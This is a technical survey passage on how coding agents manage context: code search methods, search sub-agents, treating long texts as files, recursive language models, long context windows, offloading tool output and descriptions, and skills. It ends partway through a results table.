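Agents don't always use a structural tool when they have one. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered an agent an optional call-graph tool on 20 tasks, and it mostly kept using grep. They also compared LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the repository, with Codex using grep. With the same model, LocAgent's top five guesses included every function that needed changing in 59.5% of tasks, compared with 83.2% for Codex.

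So their program, CodeAnchor, analyzes a Python repository in advance and writes its structure into comments next to the code, where grep can find it. One function, for example, has the comment "used by: fetch, lang_stats, update_catalogs". Codex then searched the repository as usual, with a prompt that didn't mention the comments.

The gains were small. On 274 GitHub issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.4%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 35.3 to 33.7. Input tokens rose by about 10% because the comments take up space. On 500 harder issues, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.1%. The comments had a clearer effect on consistency. When the researchers repeated 50 of the Lite tasks ten times, accuracy varied about half as much from run to run with the comments as without them.

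Adding further comments about configuration and data flow left accuracy on Lite unchanged and raised input tokens to 30% above the baseline. In repositories where many functions call the same few helpers, the extra links led the agent to utility code unrelated to the bug. Like an embedding index, CodeAnchor's comments have to be regenerated when the code changes. The analysis took between 7 seconds and just over 2 minutes on four repositories.

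Daniel Vaughan's *CodeGrep and the File Discovery Tax* (2026) describes a study with larger gains, in which an index combining syntax, embeddings, a code graph and BM25 raised the share of solved tasks by 7.9 percentage points. Because the index combined several methods, the result doesn't show how much the structure contributed.

### Handing the search to a sub-agent

Whichever method an agent uses, its searches fill its context with text that it mostly won't need again. One solution is for the main agent to start a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own context, to do part of the task. For example, the main agent might ask where the program computes tax on refunds, and the sub-agent would list folders, search, read files and send back a short answer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a sub-agent of this kind called Code Explorer, which can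 read files but not change them. Its intermediate results, possibly thousands of lines of code, never reach the main agent.

Suppose a sub-agent reads 40,000 tokens and returns a 500-token summary. Over the main agent's next 30 calls, the summary adds 15,000 input tokens, while the full text would have added 1.2 million. The sub-agent's own calls also cost money, so the whole task can still be more expensive.

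The main agent also loses the chance to check the evidence. If the sub-agent misreads a condition or stops one file too early, its summary may still look correct. The sub-agent usually has less information about the task, so it may leave out a detail that the main agent would have recognized as important. A summary also rarely contains the exact text an edit has to match, so the main agent often has to open the file anyway.

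Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared two agent designs on 720 questions about code in 15 Python repositories, using four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B). The first was a single agent that had embedding search and could open files. The second was a planning agent that could send a sub-agent to explore the repository with grep and similar tools. The single agent answered 65.2% of the questions correctly at a cost of $0.32 per correct answer, compared with 46.2% and $0.74 for the planner with its sub-agent.

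The single agent did better with all four models, by margins ranging from 5.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 49.6 with Gemini 3 Flash. In the setup with a sub-agent, 41.8% of the failures happened at the hand-off, where the sub-agent didn't return a usable result or the planner didn't use it properly. In 91% of those cases the agent still gave a fluent answer, so a user would have had no obvious sign of the failure.

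The gap can't be attributed to delegation alone, because the two setups also used different search methods. Hand-offs failed in 414 of nearly 2,900 runs. Even if all of those runs had produced correct answers, the setup with a sub-agent would have reached only about 61%, still short of 65.2%. An experiment with the same search tools in both setups could separate the two causes.

The test also left out the main benefit of a sub-agent. Each question started a fresh conversation, so a clean context had little time to help. In a session that lasts all day, keeping 40,000 tokens of old search results out of the main agent's context could matter much more. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues say they can't tell from their study whether it does.

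### Models trained to search

A sub-agent can also return locations instead of a summary. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took this approach with SWE-grep, a model trained only to search code. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) explains that a summary from a fast, weaker model can mislead the stronger model that reads it, and that summaries are hard to grade in training. SWE-grep therefore returns file names and line ranges, which Cognition can compare with a list of correct ones. The main agent then works from the original text.

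SWE-grep is also built for speed. It gets four turns, the last for its answer, and can make up to eight tool calls at once in each turn. Ordinary agents often take 10 to 20 turns, running one search after another. In Cognition's tests on a selection of hard bug fixes, an agent with SWE-grep solved as many tasks as one without it, in much less time.

For training, Cognition scored each search with a formula that punishes irrelevant results more than missing ones. With precision P and recall R, it is

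F = 1.25·P·R / (0.25·P + R)

A search with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.44. Cognition found that including irrelevant text did more harm than missing a relevant file, because the main agent can usually find the file with a few more searches.

In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search with grep and file reads, then put the files it suggested into the prompt of a separate coding agent. They did the same with files suggested by BM25 and an embedding model. The table shows the results on 500 GitHub issues.

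| Source of suggested files | Precision | Issues solved | Tokens per solved issue |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 0.375 | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Embedding search | 0.445 | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 0.677 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

The coding agent used 19% fewer tokens with the trained model's suggestions and 21% more with BM25's. Chen and colleagues conclude that suggestions help only above some threshold of precision. Three search methods aren't enough to establish a threshold, and 1.2 percentage points is only six issues out of 500. But a bad list of files seems to be worse than no list, at least for a fairly weak coding agent like this one.

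A search model can work with simple tools. *CodeScout* (2026) trains its agents to use an ordinary shell. They start with a broad search, check file sizes before reading, and confirm each location before reporting it.

### Choosing a method

Exact search is the best place to start when the request contains a name, an error message or some other rare string. Agents already tend to do this. In CNCF's *benchmarking ai agent retrieval strategies on kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), agents skipped embedding search when a bug report named specific files, so the tester had to order them to use it. Exact search also suits code that changes by the hour, a folder that will be searched only once, and finding the right function once the agent has found the right file.

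Embedding search is most useful when the codebase is large and fairly stable, many people search it, and their requests describe behavior in everyday language. A weak model gains more from it than a strong one, which can often guess the identifiers. An agent with an embedding index should also keep grep, because the two methods fail on different queries. If there is no index, the model can instead be asked to list likely identifiers before it searches, which takes little extra compute.

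Structural search is the right tool for finding every caller of a function before changing it. The evidence for using it to locate bugs is weaker, and agents may ignore it unless the information appears in text they already read.

A search sub-agent is most useful in a long session, where raw search results would otherwise pile up in the main agent's context. For a single question, it adds cost and another point of failure. If the main agent is going to edit the code, the sub-agent should return paths and line ranges so the main agent can read those lines itself.

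## Treating a long document as a file instead of a prompt

The commands that search a repository work on any text. If a user asks about a 400,000-token transcript, the harness can put the whole transcript in the prompt, or save it as a file and give the agent only the path. In the second case, the agent searches, slices and counts the text as it would code. This keeps the context short, but the agent may never open the passage it needs.

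### Codex on five benchmarks

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, tested this with Codex running GPT-5. They gave Codex a question and the path of a file or folder, with no advice on how to read it. They drew 200 questions from each of five benchmarks:

- LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents, dialogues, tables and code repositories.
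- Oolong-Real asks for counts and lists from transcripts of a role-playing show, such as the share of dice rolls that came up 13.
- Oolong-Synthetic asks for statistics about a long list of short items. The model has to work out each item's category for itself.
- BrowseComp-Plus has research questions whose clues are spread across a collection of 100,000 web documents.
- Natural Questions has short factual questions to answer from Wikipedia.

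The table compares Codex with three other ways of using GPT-5. "Full context" puts the text in the prompt. "Retrieval" runs one search and puts the ten best matches in the prompt. The ReAct agent can search by meaning any number of times and, on some benchmarks, open whole documents, but it has no shell.

| Benchmark | Tokens of text | Full context | Retrieval | ReAct agent | Best published | Codex |
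| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| LongBench v2 | 188,000 | 61.0 | 50.5 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 61.5 |
| Oolong-Real | 385,000 | 22.5 | 13.4 | 19.1 | 24.1 | 33.7 |
| Oolong-Synthetic | 536,000 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 31.4 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 750 million | 20.0 | 65.0 | 72.5 | 80.0 | 88.5 |
| Natural Questions | 3 trillion | 27.0 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 50.9 | 56.0 |

The two Oolong rows are the best evidence for selective reading. Codex beat full context by 11 and 13 points on them, and on Oolong-Synthetic it cost $0.19 per question instead of $1.42. On LongBench the two methods were half a point apart, which is one question out of 200, but Codex cost $0.13 instead of $0.43.

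In the last two rows, selective reading can be fairly compared only with the two search methods. No model can take in 750 million tokens, so the "full context" baseline got a random sample of 100,000, or about 0.01% of the BrowseComp-Plus collection. Cao and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 still answered a fifth of the questions because it had seen the material in training. Even with single documents, the baseline often didn't get the whole text at once. When a text exceeded 200,000 tokens, the researchers cut it into overlapping windows of that size, got an answer from each and had GPT-5 combine them.

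The "best published" scores for LongBench, BrowseComp-Plus and Natural Questions come from the full test sets, while Codex answered a sample. With 200 questions, a score of 56% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so Codex's lead on Natural Questions could be due to chance. The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 17.3% over the best published results, uses Claude Code's scores instead of Codex's on two benchmarks. With Codex alone, the average gain is about 14%.

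The figure of 3 trillion tokens looks like a mistake, since English Wikipedia has only about 5 billion words. The corpus is still far too large for any context window.

### Folders, files and retrievers

An agent can work through BrowseComp-Plus questions that a single search can't answer. One question asks for an American professional gamer who succeeded in a game released in 2020. The company that made the game has a co-founder who is married to a parenting expert. The agent first searched for "parenting and public" and found nothing useful. It then tried Riot Games, found the name of a co-founder, searched for his wife, read a document confirming her profession, and finally searched for players of the company's game Valorant. The question contained none of the names the agent needed, so later searches depended on earlier results, and it ran more than 15 in total.

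Cao and colleagues think coding agents are good at this partly because their training included so many folders of code. To test that, they ran 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions twice, once with every document in its own file and once with the whole collection in a single JSON file. Codex answered 89% correctly with the folder and 83% with the single file. With the folder, it averaged 18 `rg` searches per question, compared with 31 for the single file, and used `sed` to print a range of lines 4.5 times, compared with 0.6.

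Six questions out of 100 is a small difference, and familiarity with folders isn't the only possible explanation. Programs like `sed` work by line, and a JSON file may hold an entire document on one line. In that case, Codex would have had no convenient way to read part of a document, whatever its training. Either way, anyone preparing text for an agent is better off saving each document as a separate file with ordinary line breaks.

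Giving Codex an additional search tool often lowered its scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, its score fell from 88.5% to 84.0% with embedding search and to 78.5% with BM25. On the Oolong benchmarks, the losses ranged from 0.7 to 3.7 points. Cao and colleagues suggest that Codex relied on the new tool and explored less on its own. It ran about 15 ordinary searches per question without the added tool, 10 with BM25 and 8 with embedding search.

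That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with embedding search explored least and still beat the one with BM25. The harm isn't consistent, either. In the 100-question folder test, the agent scored 90% with embedding search and 89% without a retriever. The results of Sen and colleagues' comparison of grep and embeddings also depended on the setup, so these results are a weak reason to remove embedding search from an agent that already has it.

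### A counting question

One Oolong-Synthetic file lists 1,772 pairs of sentences, each with a date and a user number. The question is which user has the most pairs whose two sentences contradict each other. The pairs have no labels, so searching for "contradiction" wouldn't find them. Even with labels, a search would return hundreds of lines, and the model would have to tally them by user without error.

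The agent wrote a Python script instead. For each line, the script extracted the user number and the two sentences, checked for words such as "no", "not" and "never", and added one to that user's total if it found any. The first run counted 12 contradictions for user 23934 and 8 for user 46054. After looking at the output, the agent added rules for other kinds of conflict, such as "only one" against "series of", and ran the script again. The agent answered "user 23934" after writing about 300 lines of code and running no searches.

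A script like this checks every line and counts matches exactly, but it identifies contradictions by looking for words on a list. In one invented example, "The shop is closed" and "The shop is not open" agree, but the script counts a contradiction because of the word "not". In another, "The man is asleep" and "The man is running" contradict each other, but the script misses this because neither sentence contains a listed word. If three of the 12 matches for user 23934 were false and the script missed three real ones for user 46054, the true totals would be 9 and 11, and the answer would be wrong.

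The agent seems to have noticed the problem, because it tried to install a small language model trained to recognize contradictions. The installation failed, so it kept the word rules. The script that Cao and colleagues print for the dice question has a similar problem. It looks for "rolled" followed by digits, so it would miss a player who said "rolled a thirteen".

### Recursive language models

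A better script would do the counting in code and ask a language model to judge each pair. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system around that idea. It works like this:

1. The system starts a Python session, stores the entire prompt in a variable and adds a function that sends text to a language model.
2. It tells the main model how long the text is, shows a short piece from the beginning and explains how to access the rest.
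3. The main model writes code, which can print parts of the text, search it, split it up or send pieces to the other model.
4. The system runs the code and adds it to the main model's context, along with only a short extract of whatever the code printed. The full results stay in variables.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable called `Final`, whose value becomes the answer.

For the contradiction question, the main model could write something like this:

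```python
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(pairs), 100):
    batch = "\n".join(pairs[i:i+100])
    reply = llm_query("Yes or no for each pair: do they conflict?\n" + batch)
    labels += reply.split("\n")
```

That makes 18 model calls, each judging at most 100 pairs. Ordinary code then adds up the labels for each user, and none of the 1,772 pairs has to enter the main model's context.

A coding agent with a shell already has much of this if the text is in a file. But it normally starts sub-agents by writing one tool call at a time, which isn't practical for a thousand pieces of text, and it has to write its final answer token by token. A recursive language model can instead call another model inside a loop and return a variable of any length as its answer. A shell agent could also write a loop around a command that calls a model, if its harness allows it, so the two overlap.

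Zhang and colleagues compared their system with ordinary coding agents. They ran each agent twice, once with the text in the prompt and once with it in a file. The table shows scores out of 100, with the average cost per question where they reported one.

| Method | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents | Oolong | Oolong-Pairs |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tokens of text | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
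| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| OpenCode with GPT-5, in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5, in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, in the prompt | 12.0 ($2.03) | 0.0 | 40.2 ($3.43) | 0.1 ($6.75) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.1, in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
| Recursive model, no calls to other models | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
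| Recursive model, with such calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The prompt versions did badly in the first two columns largely because the text often didn't fit in the window. The Oolong column is more informative because its 131,000 tokens did fit. Moving the same text from the prompt to a file raised OpenCode's score by 20 points and Claude Code's by 8, and cut Claude Code's cost by more than two thirds. But with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, the move lowered OpenCode's Oolong score from 36 to 24.

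The task in Oolong-Pairs is to list every pair of users who meet some condition. The text is short, but the answer can be very long. In one example, 131 users qualified, which makes 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. GPT-5 alone got almost nothing right, and neither agent scored above 7 even with the text in a file. The recursive model scored 43.9 without calling any other model, so those calls can't explain most of its lead. The system's ability to build the list in code and return it as a variable probably helped a lot.

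On the other tasks, a shell agent and a recursive model scored about the same. Cao and colleagues also tested the recursive system, and Codex beat it by 7 to 11 points on LongBench and both Oolong benchmarks but practically tied with it on Natural Questions.

Some runs cost far more than the average. On Oolong, the standard deviation of the cost was $0.85, twice the average. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made a separate model call for every line of a file, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to its prompt. In one run, it built its answer in a variable at the first step, redid the work five times, then ignored the variable and wrote out a wrong answer.

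*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the study with two newer open-weight models and got mixed results. The recursive system lowered Kimi K2's Oolong score from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek v3.2 appeared to improve from 0% to 42.1%, but Wang notes that in an early run with a score of zero, the model had found the answers but written them in the wrong format. On the simple task of finding one number in a long text, both models scored 100% without the system, but with it DeepSeek fell to 85% and took 89 seconds per question instead of 3.6.

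When Wang let the called models start their own Python sessions, DeepSeek's score fell to 70%. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, it once ignored the text and listed those of nuclear physics. Each condition had only 20 questions, so the exact scores mean little, but the extra time is hard to dismiss.

Training may fix some of this. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, fine-tuned to manage its own context. On Oolong-Synthetic, it was compared with GPT-5.4, which had the full text in its context. The fine-tuned model did worse on short documents but matched GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens, where GPT-5.4's performance began to decline.

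### Fixing bugs with short and long contexts

Coding agents can fix some bugs with fairly short contexts, even though they are supposed to be the users who need long ones most. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji et al., 2026, presented at ICLR) tested mini-SWE-agent, which reads files through a plain shell, on 100 GitHub issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of the issues, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 fixed 30.3%. Successful runs mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and failed runs tended to be longer.

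This shows that an agent can fix many real bugs with only a small part of the repository in its context. It doesn't prove that the extra tokens caused the failures, since, as Raju and colleagues point out, harder bugs take longer to investigate and are also harder to fix.

They then tested the models without an agent. They gave each model 64,000 tokens of code, including every file that the correct fix changed, and asked for a patch in a single response. GPT-5-nano solved none of the tasks, and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%. Many patches had wrong line numbers or edited files that didn't exist.

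Raju and colleagues blame the long context, but the single-response test also removed the chance to run tests, reread a file or correct a badly formatted patch. They don't report a single-response test with a short context, which would have separated these causes. The models were also small and are now old. A stronger model might do much better with 64,000 tokens, so the low scores are a poor guide to how well current models handle long contexts.

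Other work on program repair suggests that which text a model is given matters more than how much. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) found that extra code helped when the model needed it to understand the fix, but otherwise could lead the model away from the fault. Given broader context for a bug about whether zero equals a false value, the model produced a speculative redesign instead of a targeted fix.

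*Skip the Compressor* (2026) compared ways of filling a fixed token budget on 300 issues, with one response per issue. Including a few whole files, copied exactly, led to more fixes than including a larger selection of text fragments or removing less important tokens. The fragments often left out the files that needed editing, and removing tokens altered the text that a patch has to quote. So an agent that has found the right file shouldn't limit how much of it to read too strictly.

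### Will larger windows make selective reading unnecessary?

The case for simply using a larger window has become much stronger. In the MRCR test, a model has to reproduce the response to one particular request in a long conversation that contains eight similar ones. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model, released in September 2026, scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on conversations of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Willison wrote that OpenAI may have solved one of the standing problems of long contexts.

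In March 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic had stopped charging extra for long prompts to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although OpenAI and Google still did so for their models of the time. Prompt caching lowers the cost further when a user asks many questions about the same document. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a 500,000-token document costs $4.00 to read once and $0.10 for each later question while it stays in the cache. Twenty questions would cost about $5.90, or 30 cents each, before output and the charge for writing to the cache. That is within the range of Codex's costs per question on single documents in Cao and colleagues' tests, although those tests used an older model.

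Putting the whole document in the prompt also prevents search errors, such as looking for the wrong word or stopping one file too early. It takes only one model call, which saves time. Some questions, such as whether a report's conclusions follow from its evidence, may have no useful word to search for.

Finding a passage is one of the easier things to do with a long text. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks of connected facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% with 200,000 tokens and 60% with 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, so length may not have been the main difficulty. But a model that gets about 40% of the answers right at every length isn't a substitute for a program that follows the connections exactly.

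*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several models did well on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks got harder. Yen and colleagues saw the same gap between finding facts and working with them when they tested how well models track edits. None of these three benchmarks included Astra, which may well do better.

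*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) makes the strongest recent argument against long contexts. It points out that a harness can turn any task with a long input into a series of short steps by storing the text and giving the model a tool for reading parts of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy across a wide range of long tasks when frequent compaction kept their contexts short.

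Belcak and colleagues also measured how much long contexts cost model providers. Serving a model with a 256,000-token window instead of a 16,000-token one made each output token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Users rarely notice, because providers usually charge the same price per token at any length. If providers start passing that cost on, long prompts will lose the advantage of flat pricing.

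Larger windows will probably replace selective reading for a single report or a small codebase, especially when a user has several questions about it. They are much less likely to replace it for large collections. The BrowseComp-Plus documents would fill a million-token window 750 times over, and many company archives are larger. Exact counts should also be done in code at any window size, even if a model has to label the items first. Besides enlarging the window, OpenAI gave Codex an experimental feature, released along with Astra, that lets the model search its earlier context windows.

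## Keeping large tool results, tool descriptions and skills in files

Command output, tool descriptions, and instructions for special kinds of work take up much of an agent's context. Unlike a repository or a transcript, they aren't already on disk when the agent starts work, but a harness can save them to files and leave only a path or a name in the context. This is usually called offloading.

| Material | What stays in the context | What goes to disk | How the agent gets it back |
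| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Long tool result or terminal log | A path, sometimes with a short preview | The full output | Prints the end of the file or searches it |
| Tool descriptions | The tools' names | What each tool does and its arguments | Lists a folder and reads one description |
| Skill | A name and a short description | Instructions, reference files and scripts | Reads the instructions, runs the scripts |

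### Long tool results

Cursor can design its own search and editing tools to return short results, but it can't control how much output a shell command or another company's tool returns. As Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery*, Cursor writes this output to a file instead of cutting it off. The agent reads the last lines of the file with `tail`, then reads more if it needs to.

In the earlier example, OpenAI's 10,000-token limit cut the useful error message from the output of a long test run. If the output is in a file, the agent can print the last 50 lines to see which test failed, then search for that test's name and read 60 lines around the match. This adds about 1,200 tokens to the context, including the error message.

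Reading from the file also takes three extra calls. If the context already holds 60,000 tokens, those calls cost about 4.5 cents at the cached Mythos 5.1 price, and adding the 1,200 tokens costs another 1.5 cents. Adding the truncated 10,000 tokens would cost 12.5 cents. With prompt caching, reading from the file is therefore cheaper right away, and its main drawback is the time the extra calls take.

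Cursor also copies output from the editor's terminal to files, such as the log of a server that runs all day. Users used to have to paste this output into the chat to ask about it. Now, when a user asks why a command failed, the agent can search the log for the relevant lines.

Web search results are also worth keeping in files. *How agents can use filesystems for context engineering* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a search that returns 10,000 tokens, most of which the agent won't need. Huang also suggests that sub-agents write their findings to files, so that the main agent can read them directly instead of relying on a retelling.

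The harness has to save a large result to a file before the model receives it. In *Regression?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that Cursor had stopped saving large results from an outside tool this way. The agent repeatedly tried to summarize the result, had its context compacted and started again. Someone replied that this was a known issue and suggested telling the agent to save the output first. The user didn't think that helped, because the agent seemed to receive the result before checking its size.

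After a tool's output is saved to a file, the agent still has to find and use what it needs from it. In Sen and colleagues' comparison, scores with grep fell by 11 points on average when its results were delivered in files.

### Why tool descriptions fill the context

A model needs to know a tool's name, purpose and arguments to call it. Harnesses normally put this information at the beginning of the context. A shell needs only a short description, but many agents also connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that provides an agent with a set of tools, often for a single service such as GitHub or Slack.

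These descriptions can take up tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example of five servers whose 58 tools take about 55,000 tokens, including about 26,000 for GitHub's 35 tools and 21,000 for Slack's 11. Adding Jira brings the total to about 72,000. Anthropic has seen tool descriptions use 134,000 tokens before anyone optimized them.

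Over a run of 50 calls, the five servers' descriptions would add up to 2.75 million input tokens, even if the agent never used Slack. A long list also makes the agent more likely to pick the wrong tool, especially when two have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

### Loading descriptions on demand

Cursor saves the descriptions of MCP tools to disk, with one folder for each server. The context contains little more than the tools' names and a prompt to look them up when a task needs them. In Cursor's own A/B test, this cut total token use by 46.9% in runs that called an MCP tool. The saving was statistically significant but varied a lot with the number of servers installed.

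Katz doesn't report whether the quality of the work changed. The figure also leaves out any run in which the agent needed an MCP tool but never looked for one, which is the main way this design could fail.

Anthropic's tool search also loads tool descriptions only when they are needed, but without a folder. A developer marks some tools as deferred, and the harness leaves their descriptions out of the initial context. The model instead gets a search tool that takes about 500 tokens. A search typically returns three to five descriptions, or about 3,000 tokens. In Anthropic's example, this reduces the context used before any work begins from 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

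Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model may have gained less because more capable models handle long lists of tools better, though two models are weak evidence for this.

The built-in search matches words or patterns in tool names and descriptions, so an agent can miss a tool whose description is vague. For example, it would have trouble finding `query_db_orders` if the description were only "Execute order query". A lookup takes one extra turn, according to Anthropic's *Manage tool context*, which recommends tool search for agents with 10 or more tools. Anthropic also advises keeping the three to five most-used tools always loaded.

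Cursor considered tool search but chose to give each server its own folder, because listing the folder shows all of that server's tools together. The agent can also search the files with `rg`, and Cursor can use them to report a server's status. Previously, if a server needed the user to log in again, the agent lost track of that server's tools. Now it can ask the user to log in.

### Manus's warning about changing tools during a run

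Manus tried the more obvious solution of loading tools only when the agent needs them, and Ji advises against adding or removing tools during a run unless it is absolutely necessary. One reason is that doing so damages the prompt cache, as described earlier. The other is that the history may still contain calls to a removed tool. This confuses the model, which may then write badly formed calls or invent actions.

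Manus keeps every description in place and blocks the tools that don't suit the current step, a technique called masking. When a model chooses its next token, it gives every option i a score zᵢ and picks it with the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Masking sets a forbidden token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Suppose the model is about to name a tool and can choose only `shell_`, with a score of 3, or `browser_`, with a score of 2. It would choose `shell_` 73% of the time. If the harness masks `shell_`, the model chooses `browser_` every time.

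Manus gives related tools the same name prefix, so the names of all browser tools start with `browser_`. To make the model use a browser tool, the harness can write the tool call up to that prefix and let the model finish the name. The harness can also force the model to answer in plain text, which Manus does whenever the user sends a new message.

Masking protects the cache and prevents some wrong choices, but it saves no space, because every description stays in the context. Keeping the descriptions in a folder saves space and also protects the cache, because the beginning of the context never changes. When the agent reads a description, the text goes at the end like any other tool result. Anthropic's tool search also leaves the cache intact, because it adds descriptions only after a search.

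### Calling tools from code

Tool results also take up context, even when the agent loads fewer tool descriptions. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a user who wants to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the context as the result of the first call, and the model then has to write it all out again as an argument to the second. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make mistakes in copying.

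Anthropic's alternative is to present each tool as a function in a file. The agent lists a folder of servers, reads the files for the two tools it needs and writes a short program, such as this invented one:

```python
text = google_drive.get_document("sales-meeting")
salesforce.update_record("lead-4821", notes=text)
print("Copied", len(text), "characters")
```

The program passes the transcript from one service to the other, and only the last line's output reaches the model. If some of the data must reach the model, the harness can replace details such as email addresses with placeholders.

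Anthropic says that reading only the necessary tool files cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or 98.7%, but it gives this figure as an example and doesn't describe a test. In its internal tests on complex research tasks, calling tools from code reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297, or 37%. This is probably a better guide to what a developer can expect. Scores also rose by about 3 points on one test and 5 on another.

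It can also save time, because when a program makes 20 tool calls, the model doesn't have to run again after each one. But the developer needs a secure place to run code that a model has written, with resource limits and monitoring.

Errors can also be harder to notice. In another of Anthropic's examples, a program adds up more than 2,000 expense items and returns the two or three employees who went over their travel budget. If some items were in euros and the program treated them as dollars, the model would receive only a plausible list of names. Anthropic recommends ordinary tool calls when the model should reason about the intermediate results.

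### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms. It contains a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description, and it can include reference files and scripts. Anthropic introduced the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* shows how Claude uses a PDF skill:

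1. When a session starts, the context includes the skill's name and description.
2. The user asks for help with a PDF form. Claude judges that the skill is relevant and reads SKILL.md.
3. SKILL.md refers to a separate file about forms, so Claude reads that as well. It would skip this file if the user only wanted a summary.
4. Claude can run a script from the skill that lists the form's fields. The list enters the context, but the script and the PDF don't.

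The name and description of the PDF skill in Anthropic's *Agent Skills* take up roughly 40 tokens. Anthropic's guideline is about 100 tokens for a skill's name and description and under 5,000 for its instructions.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal et al., 2026) measures a library of 163 skills that most of the paper's authors help maintain. The median description has 67 tokens, and the median SKILL.md has 2,857. The descriptions total 14,246 tokens, while the full library, including its reference files, has nearly 3 million.

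Opening a skill can add much more to the context than its instructions. *SkillReducer* (2026) found that the reference files of 100 skills averaged 16,700 tokens per skill. *Agent Skills* (2026), by Ling, Zhong and Huang, found that the median SKILL.md among public skills had 1,414 tokens, but the longest had 116,239. In Claude Code, a skill's instructions stay in the conversation after Claude loads them, so a skill opened by mistake keeps taking up context.

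Even short skill descriptions can together take up too much context, so Claude Code limits its list of skills to 1% of the context window by default. In a window of 200,000 tokens, that leaves room for about 30 descriptions of 67 tokens each. If the list is too long, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with those of the least-used skills. A rarely used skill can therefore lose the text that would help Claude recognize when to use it.

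### When agents don't open what they need

Offloading adds a step that the agent can skip. The web company Vercel gave agents a skill with documentation for new features of its Next.js framework. According to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the agents did not open the skill in 56% of cases, and the pass rate was 53%, the same as without the skill. Explicit instructions to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%, although the result depended heavily on their wording.

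Vercel then put an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file that the harness always loads, and the pass rate rose to 100%. Agents no longer had to decide whether to open the documentation skill, a decision they had often gotten wrong. The index took 8 KB, or about 2,000 tokens, and the documentation stayed in files. Vercel's pass rates are all consistent with a suite of only 19 tests, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

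Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, studied the problem more systematically by giving three open-weight models 82 tasks along with the skills each task needed, then adding irrelevant skills. They also tried using a separate model call to select up to five skills before the agent started. The table shows percentages. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

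| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills opened | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with skills picked first |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
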